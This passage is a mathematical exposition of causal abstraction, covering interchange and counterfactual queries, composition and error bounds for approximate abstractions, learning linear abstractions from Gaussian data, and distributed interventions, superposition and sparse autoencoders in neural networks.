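The test is also weaker if the low-level model is random, because the source run then supplies a random value and the test only compares averages. In the chain where Y = 1 and Y = 2 have different effects on Z, suppose X is an input and these two values of Y are always equally common. Every interchange query is then consistent with a high-level model that uses the average, 0.7, even though there is still no constructive abstraction.

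The weaker notion is reasonable if the test covers the inputs on which people will use the network, since settings that never occur do not affect the network's actual behavior. In practice the test uses a sample of those inputs, and others may produce hidden values that nobody has tried. Still, one failed interchange test is enough to refute a constructive abstraction, and such a test already refuted the proposed algorithm for finding the larger of two numbers.

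### Counterfactual queries

Counterfactual queries involve several worlds that share their noise, as in the question about Mary's headache. For two worlds, let λ be the distribution of the noise U, and let F_j : U ⊗ S_j → Y_j be the deterministic part of the model, opened at S_j and with only the outputs Y_j kept. The answer to the query is

$$(F_1\otimes F_2)\circ\sigma\circ\big((\mathrm{copy}_U\circ\lambda)\otimes\mathrm{id}_{S_1\otimes S_2}\big) ,$$

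where σ only rearranges wires. A counterfactual abstraction is a disjoint alignment for which these queries are consistent, with any number of worlds.

This requires more than agreement on do-queries. With τ as the identity, the earlier pair of two-bit models give the same answer to every do-query, but they give different answers to whether Y takes the same value in a world with X = 0 and a world with X = 1.

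The do-queries are enough if the noise variables are treated as inputs, as in Lorenz and Tull's version of the voting example. The two models must then agree for every value of the noise. Since τ is deterministic, it commutes with the copy map, so the models also agree when several worlds share their noise, provided that τ maps the low-level noise distribution to the high-level one.

Xia and Bareinboim had introduced the concrete version of this idea as Q-τ consistency. Their definition compares one probability at a time. In the simplest case, with a single world and the intervention do(s), it requires

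$$\sum_{y\,:\,\tau(y)=y'} P_L(y\,;\,do(s)) = P_H(y'\,;\,do(\tau(s))) .$$

The left side is the total probability of all the detailed outcomes whose summary is y′. The drug model without wealth satisfies the equation for every observational probability and for do(X = 0), where both sides are 0.1 for recovery. It fails only for do(X = 1). Xia and Bareinboim want to allow such partial claims because in most applications nobody knows the full detailed model and one can only hope to get certain quantities right. Lorenz and Tull show that Q-τ consistency for a set of concrete counterfactual queries is an upward abstraction for those queries.

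Agreement on all counterfactuals is nearly equivalent to constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that two models agree on all counterfactuals exactly when one can replace each with a model that has the same counterfactuals such that the new pair is a constructive abstraction. The replacement is necessary because different noise variables and functions can produce the same counterfactuals.

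### Abstractions in sequence

Scientists often simplify a model in stages. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that a good definition should then relate the first model to the last, and that the errors of the stages should limit the total error. For exact abstractions the first part is easy. Suppose τ relates a detailed model to an intermediate one, τ′ relates the intermediate model to a simple one, and Q_L, Q_M and Q_H are the answers to matching queries. Then

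$$\tau'\circ\tau\circ Q_L = \tau'\circ Q_M\circ\tau = Q_H\circ\tau'\circ\tau .$$

The maps between queries also compose, as π after π′ in the downward case and ω′ after ω in the upward case. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations compose, a result Geiger and colleagues also note. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami use composition to form a category whose objects are causal models and whose maps are abstractions. The models that implement a given algorithm are then those with a map into it.

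The stages must cover the same queries, though. The detailed drug model and the model that keeps wealth agree on every do-query, but the model without wealth agrees with them only on observational queries. Combining the two stages therefore gives an abstraction for observational queries only.

### Order or composition

Lorenz and Tull's definition of an upward abstraction puts no condition on how ω treats related interventions. It lacks Rubenstein and colleagues' requirement that ω preserve order, so it admits the contradictory settings of a sum that this requirement excluded.

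Lorenz and Tull suggest the stronger condition that ω should preserve composition. Doing i and then j, and translating the result, should be the same as doing ω(i) and then ω(j). This implies that ω also preserves order. Geiger and colleagues define i ≤ j to mean that doing j and then i has the same result as doing j alone. When ω preserves composition, the same equation holds for ω(j) and ω(i), so ω(i) ≤ ω(j).

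The converse fails. Suppose a circuit has two switches in series, both normally off, and the high-level model has a variable for whether the circuit is closed. Turning on either switch alone leaves the circuit open, so ω can send each of these interventions to "do nothing" and send turning on both to do(closed). All the consistency equations hold and ω preserves order. But ω does not preserve composition, because doing nothing twice would then have to close the circuit. Leaving the single-switch interventions out of the domain of ω fixes this. The loss seems minor, since the high-level model cannot describe those interventions properly.

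Composition also works for a wider range of interventions. An intervention that reverses whatever a mechanism would have produced restores the original mechanism when applied twice, so by the definition above it does not even satisfy i ≤ i. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only sets of interventions that behave like do-interventions. For constructive abstractions, the choice makes no difference, because ω preserves composition automatically. A later setting overrides an earlier one on whole groups of low-level variables, and τ translates each group separately.

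### Queries or mechanisms

The query view covers more than the mechanism view. Englberger and Dhami leave open whether exact transformations fit into their framework, but Proposition 22 shows that they fit into Lorenz and Tull's. The query view also covers constructive abstractions whose alignment violates the graph conditions of Theorem 51.

Downward abstraction also applies to quantum circuits, because it does not need copy maps. Lorenz and Tull describe the equations a classical causal model would have to satisfy to explain a circuit, such as one that guesses a photograph's location from the weather and the type of road. They have not tried this on a trained circuit. The parts that one replaces with values from a single other run must also have no path between them.

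Lorenz and Tull's definition is so general that "abstraction" means little until the user chooses the queries. The network for the larger of two numbers and the one-bit algorithm that failed the interchange test compute the same function. If the only queries are about inputs and outputs, the algorithm is therefore a valid abstraction of the network, even though it misdescribes what happens inside.

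A mechanism-level abstraction gives a low-level diagram for each high-level mechanism, so one can identify the part of the detailed model that implements it and, if an equation fails, which mechanism is responsible. Agreement on even a rich set of queries does not establish this correspondence between parts. Do-queries recover nearly the same equation for each mechanism, but when two high-level mechanisms share a low-level variable, as in the example with the deleted Z, no separate part of the detailed model corresponds to either.

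How much this matters depends on whether all the useful constructive abstractions are mechanism-level, which Lorenz and Tull leave as an open question. If they are, do-queries are only a convenience. The only evidence so far is that Beckers and Halpern's main examples are mechanism-level. This evidence is weak because people made up those examples by sorting variables into tidy groups, and nobody designs the hidden layers of a trained network that way.

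## Abstraction between whole distributions, and abstraction with error

The definitions so far assume that we know how both models respond to interventions and that their responses match exactly. But two teams that record the same brain at different resolutions usually have only their recordings, and a simple summary rarely fits perfectly. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) compare whole distributions, without assuming that the responses to interventions are known. Rischel and Weichwald allow inexact matches and measure how far the models are from satisfying the consistency equation.

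### A causal model with one arrow

In a structural causal model, we can substitute the equations into one another until every variable depends only on the noise. For example, X = U₁ and Y = 2X + U₂ become the function that sends (u₁, u₂) to (u₁, 2u₁ + u₂). D'Acunto and colleagues call this a mixing function. They use the same category of diagrams, Ind, for every model. It has two objects and one arrow between them. A causal model is a functor from Ind to Prob, the category of probability spaces. The functor sends the first object to the noise variables with their distribution, the second object to the observed variables with their distribution, and the arrow to the mixing function m.

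An abstraction is a natural transformation between two such functors. It consists of a function τ_noise between the noise variables and a function τ_obs between the observed ones, with

$$\tau_{\text{obs}}\circ m_L = m_H\circ\tau_{\text{noise}} .$$

Ind has only one arrow, so there is only one equation. As in other definitions, the equation comes with an assignment of low-level variables to high-level ones.

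The functor does not record the model's graph. Let X copy its noise U, let Y copy X, and let Z copy either X or Y. Both models send u to (u, u, u), so they give the same functor. But after do(Y = 0), Z is u if it copies X and 0 if it copies Y. The model after an intervention is therefore a separate functor, which the original one does not determine. With a functor on Syn(G), surgery on the diagram produces the intervened model. Lorenz and Tull note in their 2026 paper that these functors differ from theirs, and leave the connection for future work.

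D'Acunto and colleagues don't use the graph because in many applications nobody knows it. Their method also doesn't need the mechanisms, interventional data or samples that the two teams collected jointly. It needs the distribution of the observed variables in each model and at least partial knowledge of which low-level variables belong to which high-level one. Neuroscientists often have such knowledge, since they can tell from a small brain region's location which lobe it belongs to.

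A follow-up, *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025), adds that string-diagram accounts are more suited to deterministic models with discrete distributions. This is too narrow, because the mechanisms in those accounts are channels, and Fritz and Klingler's independence test also covers Gaussian ones. The main difference is that the string-diagram accounts use a functor on Syn(G), which requires a graph G.

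### The semantic embedding principle

Many functions can turn one distribution into another, so D'Acunto and colleagues add a condition. The semantic embedding principle requires τ_obs to have a right inverse β, which is a function from high-level values to low-level ones with

$$\tau_{\text{obs}}\circ\beta = \mathrm{id} .$$

If we embed a high-level state in the detailed model and then summarise it, we must get the same state back. Summarising first and then embedding may lose information. Englberger and Dhami's effect-focused abstractions contain a similar map, but theirs is random. For finite sets, every surjective function has a right inverse, so the principle adds nothing to the usual requirement that τ be surjective.

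It has more content when the variables are real numbers and τ_obs is linear. Suppose there are ℓ low-level and h high-level variables, and write τ_obs(x) = Vᵀx for a matrix V with ℓ rows and h columns. D'Acunto and colleagues implement the principle by requiring

$$V^{\mathsf T}V = I_h ,$$

so that β(y) = Vy is a right inverse. The matrices that satisfy this equation form a curved space called the Stiefel manifold. In a constructive abstraction, each low-level variable contributes to only one high-level variable, so the columns of V do not overlap. The equation then just says that the squared weights in each column sum to 1.

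For total cholesterol, equal weights give the summary (LDL + HDL)/√2. If LDL is 3 and HDL is 1, the summary is 4/√2, and embedding it back gives 2 for each. The total is still 4, but the difference between LDL and HDL is lost.

D'Acunto and colleagues apply this to Gaussian distributions with mean zero, which their covariance matrices Σ_L and Σ_H describe completely. The summarised low-level distribution equals the high-level one exactly when

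$$V^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_L V = \Sigma_H .$$

Their algorithms look for a V that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. This divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and it is zero when the two are equal.

Matching the distributions perfectly does not prove that a map is a causal abstraction. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent with variance 1, and let Z be X₁ plus noise. Let the high-level model keep Z and replace X₁ and X₂ with Y = (X₁ + X₂)/√2. A mechanism that sets Z to Y/√2 plus suitable noise reproduces the joint distribution of Y and Z exactly. In the detailed model, setting X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0 makes Y = √2 and the average of Z equal to 2. Setting X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 leaves Y the same but makes the average of Z equal to 0. The high-level model predicts an average of 1 in both cases. D'Acunto and colleagues avoid such cases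 by assuming that a true constructive abstraction exists. They acknowledge that even then, a map that matches the distributions may not be the true one.

### What the algorithms recover

D'Acunto and colleagues compared three of their own algorithms in synthetic experiments that reduce 12 variables to 2, 4 or 6. For each size, they generated 30 true maps, told the algorithms which variables belong together, and ran each algorithm from 50 starting points. All three matched the high-level distribution closely. The weights came close to the true ones with 4 or 6 high-level variables, but were far off with 2.

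Counting unknowns and constraints explains this. The 12 weights must satisfy one length condition per column, which leaves 12 − h free numbers. The covariance equation adds h(h + 1)/2 constraints. With h = 2, there are 10 free numbers and 3 constraints, so a whole family of maps fits perfectly and more data cannot help. With h = 4, there are only 8 free numbers and 10 constraints.

A second experiment reduced 4 variables to 2 and withheld the correct assignment for a quarter, half or three quarters of the variables. Of the three algorithms, only CLinSEPAL reliably returned a constructive map at all three fractions. It requires each low-level variable to be assigned to exactly one high-level variable, whereas the other two only penalise weights in the wrong places.

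D'Acunto and colleagues also tested CLinSEPAL on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. They took one adult's recordings from 45 brain regions and produced the high-level data by applying a map they had chosen. When the high-level data described 14 larger regions, CLinSEPAL recovered the map. With 8 functional networks and some uncertainty about which regions belong to which network, it found the right grouping when the uncertainty was small and made mistakes when it was larger. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a linear abstraction in realistic data when there is one, but not whether real brain data at two resolutions are related in this way.

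*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) introduces a faster algorithm, SPECTRAL, which searches directly for solutions of the covariance equation. It performs about as well as the three earlier algorithms on the same 12-variable data and, unlike them, can handle distributions that do not vary in every direction.

They use it to find all the abstractions among ten models with 2 to 20 variables each. Ten models form 45 pairs, but because abstractions compose, not every pair needs a separate search. In a chain of ten models, nine successful searches therefore settle all 45 pairs. A quick test can rule out further pairs. Let λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λ_ℓ be the eigenvalues of Σ_L and κ₁ ≤ … ≤ κ_h those of Σ_H. An abstraction of this kind can exist only if

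$$\lambda_i \le \kappa_i \le \lambda_{i+\ell-h}\quad\text{for every } i .$$

The search returned no false abstractions in 30 simulations each for a chain, a star and a tree. With up to 100 starting points per pair, it found nearly all the true ones.

In these simulated networks, each finer distribution is an embedded copy of the coarsest one. A 20-variable model built on a 2-variable one then varies in only two directions and has no randomness of its own. Most detailed models do have their own randomness, so *Networks of Causal Abstractions* also defines a weaker condition, smoothness, measured by adding up the distances between each high-level distribution and the summary of the low-level one. A small total means the abstractions hold approximately, at least for observational data.

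The same paper extends the method to mixtures of Gaussians, which arise when a system switches between several sets of mechanisms. In one test, D'Acunto and colleagues reduced a six-variable mixture to two variables in two ways and tried every grouping of the six. The correct grouping brought the distance below 0.0001 when a constructive map had produced the two variables, but no grouping brought it below 0.1 when every low-level variable had contributed to both high-level variables.

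They also simulate five trading agents using American industry portfolios, which a public data library divides into 5 or 10 industries. They fit a causal model to the coarsest agent's data and generate the other agents' distributions from it. The algorithm recovers every link between the agents but gets the weights slightly wrong. These errors change how an agent spreads money within a group of industries but hardly affect the split between groups. As in the brain experiment, only one level of the data is real. The 2026 paper concedes that real-world applications are still largely lacking.

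### Measuring how far the equation fails

Rischel and Weichwald work with finite sets, known graphs and channels. Besides the abstraction map τ, they use an intervention kernel κ, which is a channel that turns each high-level setting into a random low-level one. For total cholesterol, κ describes the diets that people would use to change it. Let Q_H be the high-level model's response to setting a group S of variables, and Q_L the low-level model's response to setting the corresponding variables. The error for S is the distance

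$$d\big(Q_H,\ \tau\circ Q_L\circ\kappa\big) ,$$

where one takes the worst case over all values of S. The error of the abstraction is the largest such distance over all choices of S.

For d they choose the Jensen–Shannon distance. If we toss a fair coin to choose which of two distributions to sample from, the distance between them is the square root of the number of bits of information the sample gives about the toss. It is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcomes in common.

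Rischel and Weichwald avoid KL divergence because small errors can combine into a large one. In their example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect the temperature of a room, which has 100 levels. The first simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and the next ignores both. When both machines are set to 100, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the first and last models is 1.52. The detailed model gives a temperature above the lowest level in 39% of cases, and the final one in about 1%. The paper prints 0.01%, which does not fit its own formulas. Rischel and Weichwald prove that, with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the combined error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors. In the example, the separate errors are 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

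The proof is easier with total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)| .$$

For two channels f and g from X to Y, let d(f, g) be the largest distance between corresponding rows. Applying another channel h to the outputs cannot increase it, because for every x

$$\begin{aligned}
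\tfrac12\sum_z\Big|\sum_y h(z\mid y)\big(f(y\mid x)-g(y\mid x)\big)\Big|
&\le \tfrac12\sum_y\Big(\sum_z h(z\mid y)\Big)\big|f(y\mid x)-g(y\mid x)\big|\\
&= \tfrac12\sum_y\big|f(y\mid x)-g(y\mid x)\big| .
\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because each row of h sums to 1, which is the discarding rule for Markov categories. Applying a channel k before f and g averages their rows, and an average of distances is no larger than the largest one.

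Now take two successive abstractions, τ and τ′, between models that answer matching queries with Q_L, Q_M and Q_H. Suppose that the consistency equations fail by e and e′:

$$d(\tau\circ Q_L,\ Q_M\circ\tau) = e,\qquad d(\tau'\circ Q_M,\ Q_H\circ\tau') = e' .$$

By the triangle inequality,

$$\begin{aligned}
d(\tau'\circ\tau\circ Q_L,\ Q_H\circ\tau'\circ\tau)
&\le d(\tau'\circ\tau\circ Q_L,\ \tau'\circ Q_M\circ\tau) + d(\tau'\circ Q_M\circ\tau,\ Q_H\circ\tau'\circ\tau)\\
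&\le e + e' .
\end{aligned}$$

The same argument works with intervention kernels. Rischel and Weichwald generalize it with an enriched category, in which the channels between any two sets form a metric space and the distance between two composites is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. For the air conditioners, the two total variation errors are 0.22 and 0.16 and the combined error is their sum, 0.38, so the bound cannot be improved in general. The bound can become useless over many steps, because ten steps with an error of 0.1 each give a bound of 1, which every pair of models satisfies.

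In the earlier chain X → Y → Z, "high" merges two values of Y that give Z = 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. If the high-level mechanism uses 0.7, the consistency equation for setting Y is off by 0.1 for each value. Any other number would be more than 0.1 from either 0.8 or 0.6. The largest Jensen–Shannon distance is also about 0.1.

The coin in the definition of the Jensen–Shannon distance suggests a way to compare a model with reality. An experimenter secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to carry out an intervention or sample its outcome from the model. A second person sees the outcome and guesses where it came from. The better the best possible guesser does, the larger the model's error. If a detailed model has done well in such tests, the bound limits the error of its simplified versions without new experiments, provided that people carry out the simplified model's interventions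 as κ describes.

### Exact or approximate

Lorenz and Tull define abstraction by an exact equation and mention Rischel and Weichwald's error bounds as related work. Critics object that in useful abstractions, some ignored detail almost always affects the outcome. If so, exact abstraction is an extreme case, and most of the work may remain after developing a theory of it. Defenders of starting with exact definitions reply that they are simpler and that most of the results should carry over to approximate ones.

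Suppose that in a mechanism-level abstraction, the equation for each high-level mechanism A holds with an error of e_A in total variation. We can start with the summarised output of the low-level diagram and replace its parts with high-level mechanisms one at a time, from effects to causes. The abstraction map is deterministic, so it passes through the copy maps. Each replacement adds an error of at most e_A, and a network diagram contains each mechanism only once. The error under any do-intervention is therefore at most the sum of e_A over the variables that the intervention does not set. Checking the n mechanisms is still enough to cover all 2ⁿ sets of interventions.

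Conditioning on evidence can increase the error, because it rescales probabilities and so isn't a channel. Suppose a symptom occurs in 2% of patients, and half of the patients with it recover. A high-level model in which they all recover, and which is otherwise correct, has a total variation error of only 0.01. But for a patient with the symptom, its probability of recovery is wrong by 50 percentage points. Counterfactual questions, such as the one about Mary's headache, involve conditioning on what happened, so a small error for every intervention does not guarantee good answers to them.

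An approximate definition also needs a distance between distributions. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance ignore how far apart the outcomes are. If the temperature will certainly be 20 degrees, a model that predicts 21 has the maximum error of 1, as does one that predicts 50. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed an error measure that uses a distance between outcomes. Rischel and Weichwald object that modellers would have to decide how much errors in the high-level variables matter before they have settled on those variables. They add that anyone who knows what the model is for can test it on that task directly. The first objection is reasonable for newly invented variables but less so for temperatures, which already have a scale.

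If one uses a distance between outcomes, the usual choice is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The total error along a path of maps between models is then guaranteed to be at most the sum of the individual errors only if the maps never stretch distances. D'Acunto and colleagues' linear maps satisfy this condition because VᵀV = I_h, so this bound holds for Wasserstein errors along paths in their networks. It is not guaranteed for KL divergence, which they use for single Gaussians.

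The best high-level probability can also depend on how often each input occurs. Suppose that Y = 1 is three times as common as Y = 2 in the chain. The probability for "high" that minimises the worst error is still 0.7, but the probability that matches the observed frequency of Z = 1 is 0.75. The average total variation error is smallest at 0.8, where it is 0.05, because the model is then exactly right in three quarters of the cases. The average error of two steps combined is also at most the sum of their average errors, provided that the average for the second step is taken over the summaries of the first step's inputs.

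Finally, we have to specify which interventions count and how people carry them out. When the high-level probability is 0.7, Rischel and Weichwald's error for setting Y to "high" is 0 if people choose between the two low-level values with a fair coin, and 0.1 if they always choose Y = 1. The consistency equation without a kernel also gives 0.1, because it tests each low-level value separately.

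## Concepts spread across many neurons

Constructive abstraction assigns disjoint sets of low-level variables to the high-level variables. This works for voters grouped into three blocks. In a trained neural network, the obvious low-level variables are the neurons, but a concept often involves many neurons, which often contribute to other concepts too. Lorenz and Tull keep the sets disjoint but allow low-level variables other than neurons. Englberger and Dhami instead relax the functor that turns diagrams into functions.

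### A network as a causal model

A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in the layer below. With two inputs it might compute

$$h = g(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + k) ,$$

where training has fixed the numbers w₁, w₂ and k, and g is some simple function. In a diagram this is a deterministic box c_h : X₁ ⊗ X₂ → H. Copy maps carry the result to every neuron that uses it. If no neuron feeds back into an earlier one, the whole diagram is a network diagram, and the network's inputs have no mechanisms. A trained network is therefore an open causal model whose mechanisms are all functions.

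Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) describe networks more generally in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). They define a compositional model as a functor from a category of diagrams (the structure) to a category of actual processes (the semantics). A causal model is the special case in which the boxes are mechanisms. Other boxes can have several outputs, so a box can represent a neuron, a layer or a larger component. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also fit this description if the input length is fixed.

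The functor does not specify what any wire means. Tull and colleagues treat meaning as a separate, partial assignment that names a wire, such as "brightness", and interprets its values, such as 0 as dark and 1 as bright. In most networks, only the inputs and outputs come with such an interpretation. Setting a neuron to 0 has a definite effect on the output whether or not the neuron means anything, but this effect is a fact only about the network. If a network predicts cancer from medical records, interventions on its neurons show how it arrives at a prediction, but not necessarily what causes cancer.

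Randomness can enter a network at its inputs, at its outputs or in between. If p is the distribution of inputs and M is the network's function, then M ∘ p is the distribution of outputs. Here p covers the whole input as a single variable, because the pixels of a photograph, for example, are not independent. A language model's last layer gives a probability for each possible next word, and the program samples a word from these probabilities, so this last box is a channel. Some networks, such as image generators, also receive random numbers while they run. The noise is then an extra input with its own distribution λ, and the network becomes M ∘ (id ⊗ λ).

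We can ignore all this for the deterministic part. If τ ∘ L = H ∘ τ holds for every input, composing both sides with any input distribution p shows that it holds for p too.

Englberger and Dhami use the same picture, with functors into Set, to describe the search for circuits, which are the parts of a network that perform a task. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, a task is a model with two variables and one arrow from input to output. A circuit is a submodel of the network that already has this small model as an abstraction.

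### Two neurons and two concepts

Here is a small network that multiplies two numbers:

$$h_1 = x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2 = x_1-x_2,\qquad y = \tfrac14(h_1^2-h_2^2) = x_1x_2 .$$

On the input (2, 1), the two neurons have activations (3, 1) and the output is 2. Now define

$$a = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,x_1,\qquad b = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,x_2 .$$

So a carries the first factor, b carries the second, and y = ab/2. Neither neuron carries a factor by itself. For instance, h₁ is 3 on both the input (2, 1) and the input (−1, 4).

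Suppose we want to set a to 0 and leave b alone. At the activations (3, 1), a is 4/√2 and b is 2/√2. To get back to the neurons we use h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2, which for a = 0 gives (1, −1). The output is then 0, as it should be when the first factor is 0. In general, the intervention makes the replacements

$$h_1 \mapsto \tfrac12(h_1-h_2),\qquad h_2\mapsto\tfrac12(h_2-h_1) .$$

Both neurons change, and each neuron's new value depends on the other's old value. This is not a do-intervention on the neurons, because a do-intervention sets the same values for every input. On the input (2, 3), the activations are (5, −1), and setting a to 0 gives (3, −3) instead of (1, −1).

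It is still an intervention in Lorenz and Tull's general sense, a change of mechanisms. Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives the new mechanisms h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = −x₂. Both neurons lose their arrow from x₁. Writing the new mechanisms in terms of the inputs avoids the cycle we would get by drawing arrows from h₁ to h₂ and back.

### Changing coordinates first

Lorenz and Tull turn this calculation into a definition. They collect all the mechanisms of a deterministic model into one function 𝓕, which takes a value for every variable and updates them all at once. Inputs keep their values, and every other variable gets what its mechanism returns for the old values of its parents:

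$$\mathcal F(x_1,x_2,h_1,h_2,y) = \big(x_1,\;x_2,\;x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2,\;\tfrac14(h_1^2-h_2^2)\big) .$$

The first update changes (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 3, 1, 0), and the second gives (2, 1, 3, 1, 2), which further updates leave unchanged. For each input, the state the network reaches is the only one that 𝓕 leaves fixed.

Let ρ be the invertible map that replaces h₁ and h₂ by a and b. In the new coordinates, the update is

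$$\rho\circ\mathcal F\circ\rho^{-1} : (x_1,x_2,a,b,y)\mapsto\big(x_1,\;x_2,\;\sqrt2\,x_1,\;\sqrt2\,x_2,\;\tfrac12ab\big) .$$

This gives a new causal model with the arrows x₁ → a, x₂ → b, a → y and b → y. It has four arrows, while the model with neurons has six.

An invertible map ρ works only if it sends inputs to inputs and the new arrows don't form a cycle. Mixing neurons within one layer is always safe, because their mechanisms use only earlier layers. Mixing neurons from different layers can create a cycle. For example, suppose a chain has h = x and y = h, and the new variables are u = h + y and v = h − y. The updated value of u is x + h, which equals x + (u + v)/2, so u would be its own parent. The same conditions must hold after each intervention under consideration.

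In the new model, setting a to 0 is an ordinary do-intervention. To carry it back to the neurons, write break₀ for the map that discards the value of a, puts 0 in its place and leaves everything else alone. The update function after the intervention is

$$\mathcal F_{a=0} = \rho^{-1}\circ(\mathrm{break}_0\circ\rho\circ\mathcal F\circ\rho^{-1})\circ\rho = \rho^{-1}\circ\mathrm{break}_0\circ\rho\circ\mathcal F .$$

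For the multiplication network this again gives h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = −x₂. Lorenz and Tull call it a distributed do-intervention.

The last step is an ordinary constructive abstraction that starts from the new model. Suppose the high-level model only multiplies signs. Its variables A and B copy the signs of the two inputs, and Y is the product of A and B, where each sign can be −, 0 or +. The alignment assigns a to A and b to B, and τ takes the sign of each number. If we set a to any value, the sign of ab/2 is still the sign of a times the sign of b, so the consistency equations hold. Going from the neurons to the signs takes ρ and then τ, and Lorenz and Tull call the combination an iso-constructive abstraction. Its consistency equation is

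$$\tau\circ\rho\circ L_{\rho^{-1}(\sigma)} = H_{\omega(\sigma)}\circ\tau\circ\rho ,$$

where σ is a do-intervention in the new coordinates, and L and H are the functions from inputs to all other variables after the intervention shown. On the left, τ and ρ act on those other variables, and on the right they act on the inputs.

We cannot assign A and B disjoint sets of the original neurons, because determining the sign of x₁ requires both h₁ and h₂. Merging A and B into one variable and assigning both neurons to it gives a valid constructive abstraction, but the high-level model then has no intervention that sets A alone.

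Lorenz and Tull also define a version in which the new value of *a* comes from another run of the network. Geiger and colleagues had already used such interventions but had not defined the corresponding abstraction.

The definition still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing ρ, which need not be a rotation or even linear. Consider another multiplication network, for positive numbers only, whose hidden layer copies the inputs and whose last step multiplies them:

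$$h_1=x_1,\qquad h_2=x_2,\qquad y=h_1h_2 .$$

Suppose ρ replaces h₁ with the product q = h₁h₂ and keeps h₂. This map is invertible on positive numbers and creates no cycle. In the new coordinates, the hidden layer already contains the product, and the last step only copies it. An abstraction built on this ρ would place the multiplication one layer too early, because ρ itself computes the product. So a claim that a network implements some algorithm means little unless we know which maps ρ were allowed.

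### Strict, strong and lax functors

Englberger and Dhami start from a graph whose variables are the concepts themselves, with the arrows A → Y and B → Y. The functor F gives each concept a set of values, F(A) = F(B) = ℝ, and gives the pair the set F(A ⊗ B) = ℝ² of activations. It also comes with a function

$$\varphi : F(A)\times F(B)\to F(A\otimes B)$$

that turns separate values of the concepts into a joint state of the neurons. They distinguish functors by what φ is like.

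| Functor | Condition on φ | Intended case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | the identity | each concept has its own neuron |
| Strong | invertible | rotated concepts |
| Lax | need not be invertible | three concepts in two dimensions |

In the multiplication network, φ(a, b) = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), which is ρ⁻¹ restricted to the hidden layer. We can turn this strong functor into a strict one by absorbing φ into the next mechanism. The box for Y then has the value F(c_Y) ∘ φ, which sends (a, b) to ab/2, as in Lorenz and Tull's new model. The two proposals therefore agree for rotated concepts. Lorenz and Tull already assume strong functors throughout their paper. Their proposal adds the test for cycles and a formula for the intervention on the neurons.

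The proposals part over superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Let three concepts correspond to three directions in the plane at 120° to one another:

$$\varphi(a,b,c) = a\,(1,0)+b\,\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)+c\,\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big) .$$

Lorenz and Tull's method has no sensible choice of ρ here. Invertible maps between ℝ² and ℝ³ exist, but none is continuous, let alone linear. Englberger and Dhami propose a lax functor for this case.

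There is a problem with discarding, though. The three directions add up to zero, so φ(1, 1, 1) = φ(0, 0, 0) = (0, 0). Discarding B and C is a diagram from A ⊗ B ⊗ C to A, and F has to turn it into a function r from ℝ² to ℝ. If F respects discarding, as Englberger and Dhami require of functors between Markov categories, then r must recover the first concept:

$$r(\varphi(a,b,c)) = a .$$

But then r(0, 0) would have to be both 1 and 0. The same argument shows that φ must always be one-to-one, even for a lax functor. Laxness allows the neurons to have states that no combination of concepts produces, as Englberger and Dhami also mention, but it does not allow two combinations to share a state. Some combinations always share a state when three real-valued concepts lie along three directions in a plane.

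The argument does not rule out concepts with only a few values. For example, if three concepts are each either absent or present, and their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the eight combinations give eight different points.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder e turns a vector of activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder d multiplies each feature by a fixed direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

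Englberger and Dhami suggest viewing the original network as a lax functor F and the model with separate features as a strict functor F_sparse. Training the autoencoder then amounts to looking for a natural transformation between them, with the encoder as one of its components. For the next mechanism in the network, the naturality equation is

$$\tau_Y\circ F(c_Y) = F_{\text{sparse}}(c_Y)\circ e .$$

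This proposal includes no theorem that training produces such a transformation, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does in general.

One reason is that the equation can hold for meaningless features. Suppose the decoder recovers the activations perfectly, so that d ∘ e = id. If τ_Y is the identity, we can define F_sparse(c_Y) as F(c_Y) ∘ d, and the equation holds. This works for any lossless code, including a scrambled one.

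The extra content has to come from treating the features as separate variables. For that, the encoder must recover each concept from the joint state:

$$e(\varphi(a,b,c)) = (a,b,c) .$$

In the example with three directions at 120°, suppose the encoder measures how far the vector points in each direction and replaces negative results with 0. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the encoder correctly returns (1, 0, 0). If the first two are both active at strength 1, it returns (½, ½, 0). A more elaborate encoder could recover (1, 1, 0), because every vector in the plane can be written in only one way as a sum of at most two of the directions with positive weights. No encoder can recover (1, 1, 1), because it produces the same activations as (0, 0, 0). The equation can therefore hold only for sparse combinations, and it does not apply when someone sets all three features to 1.

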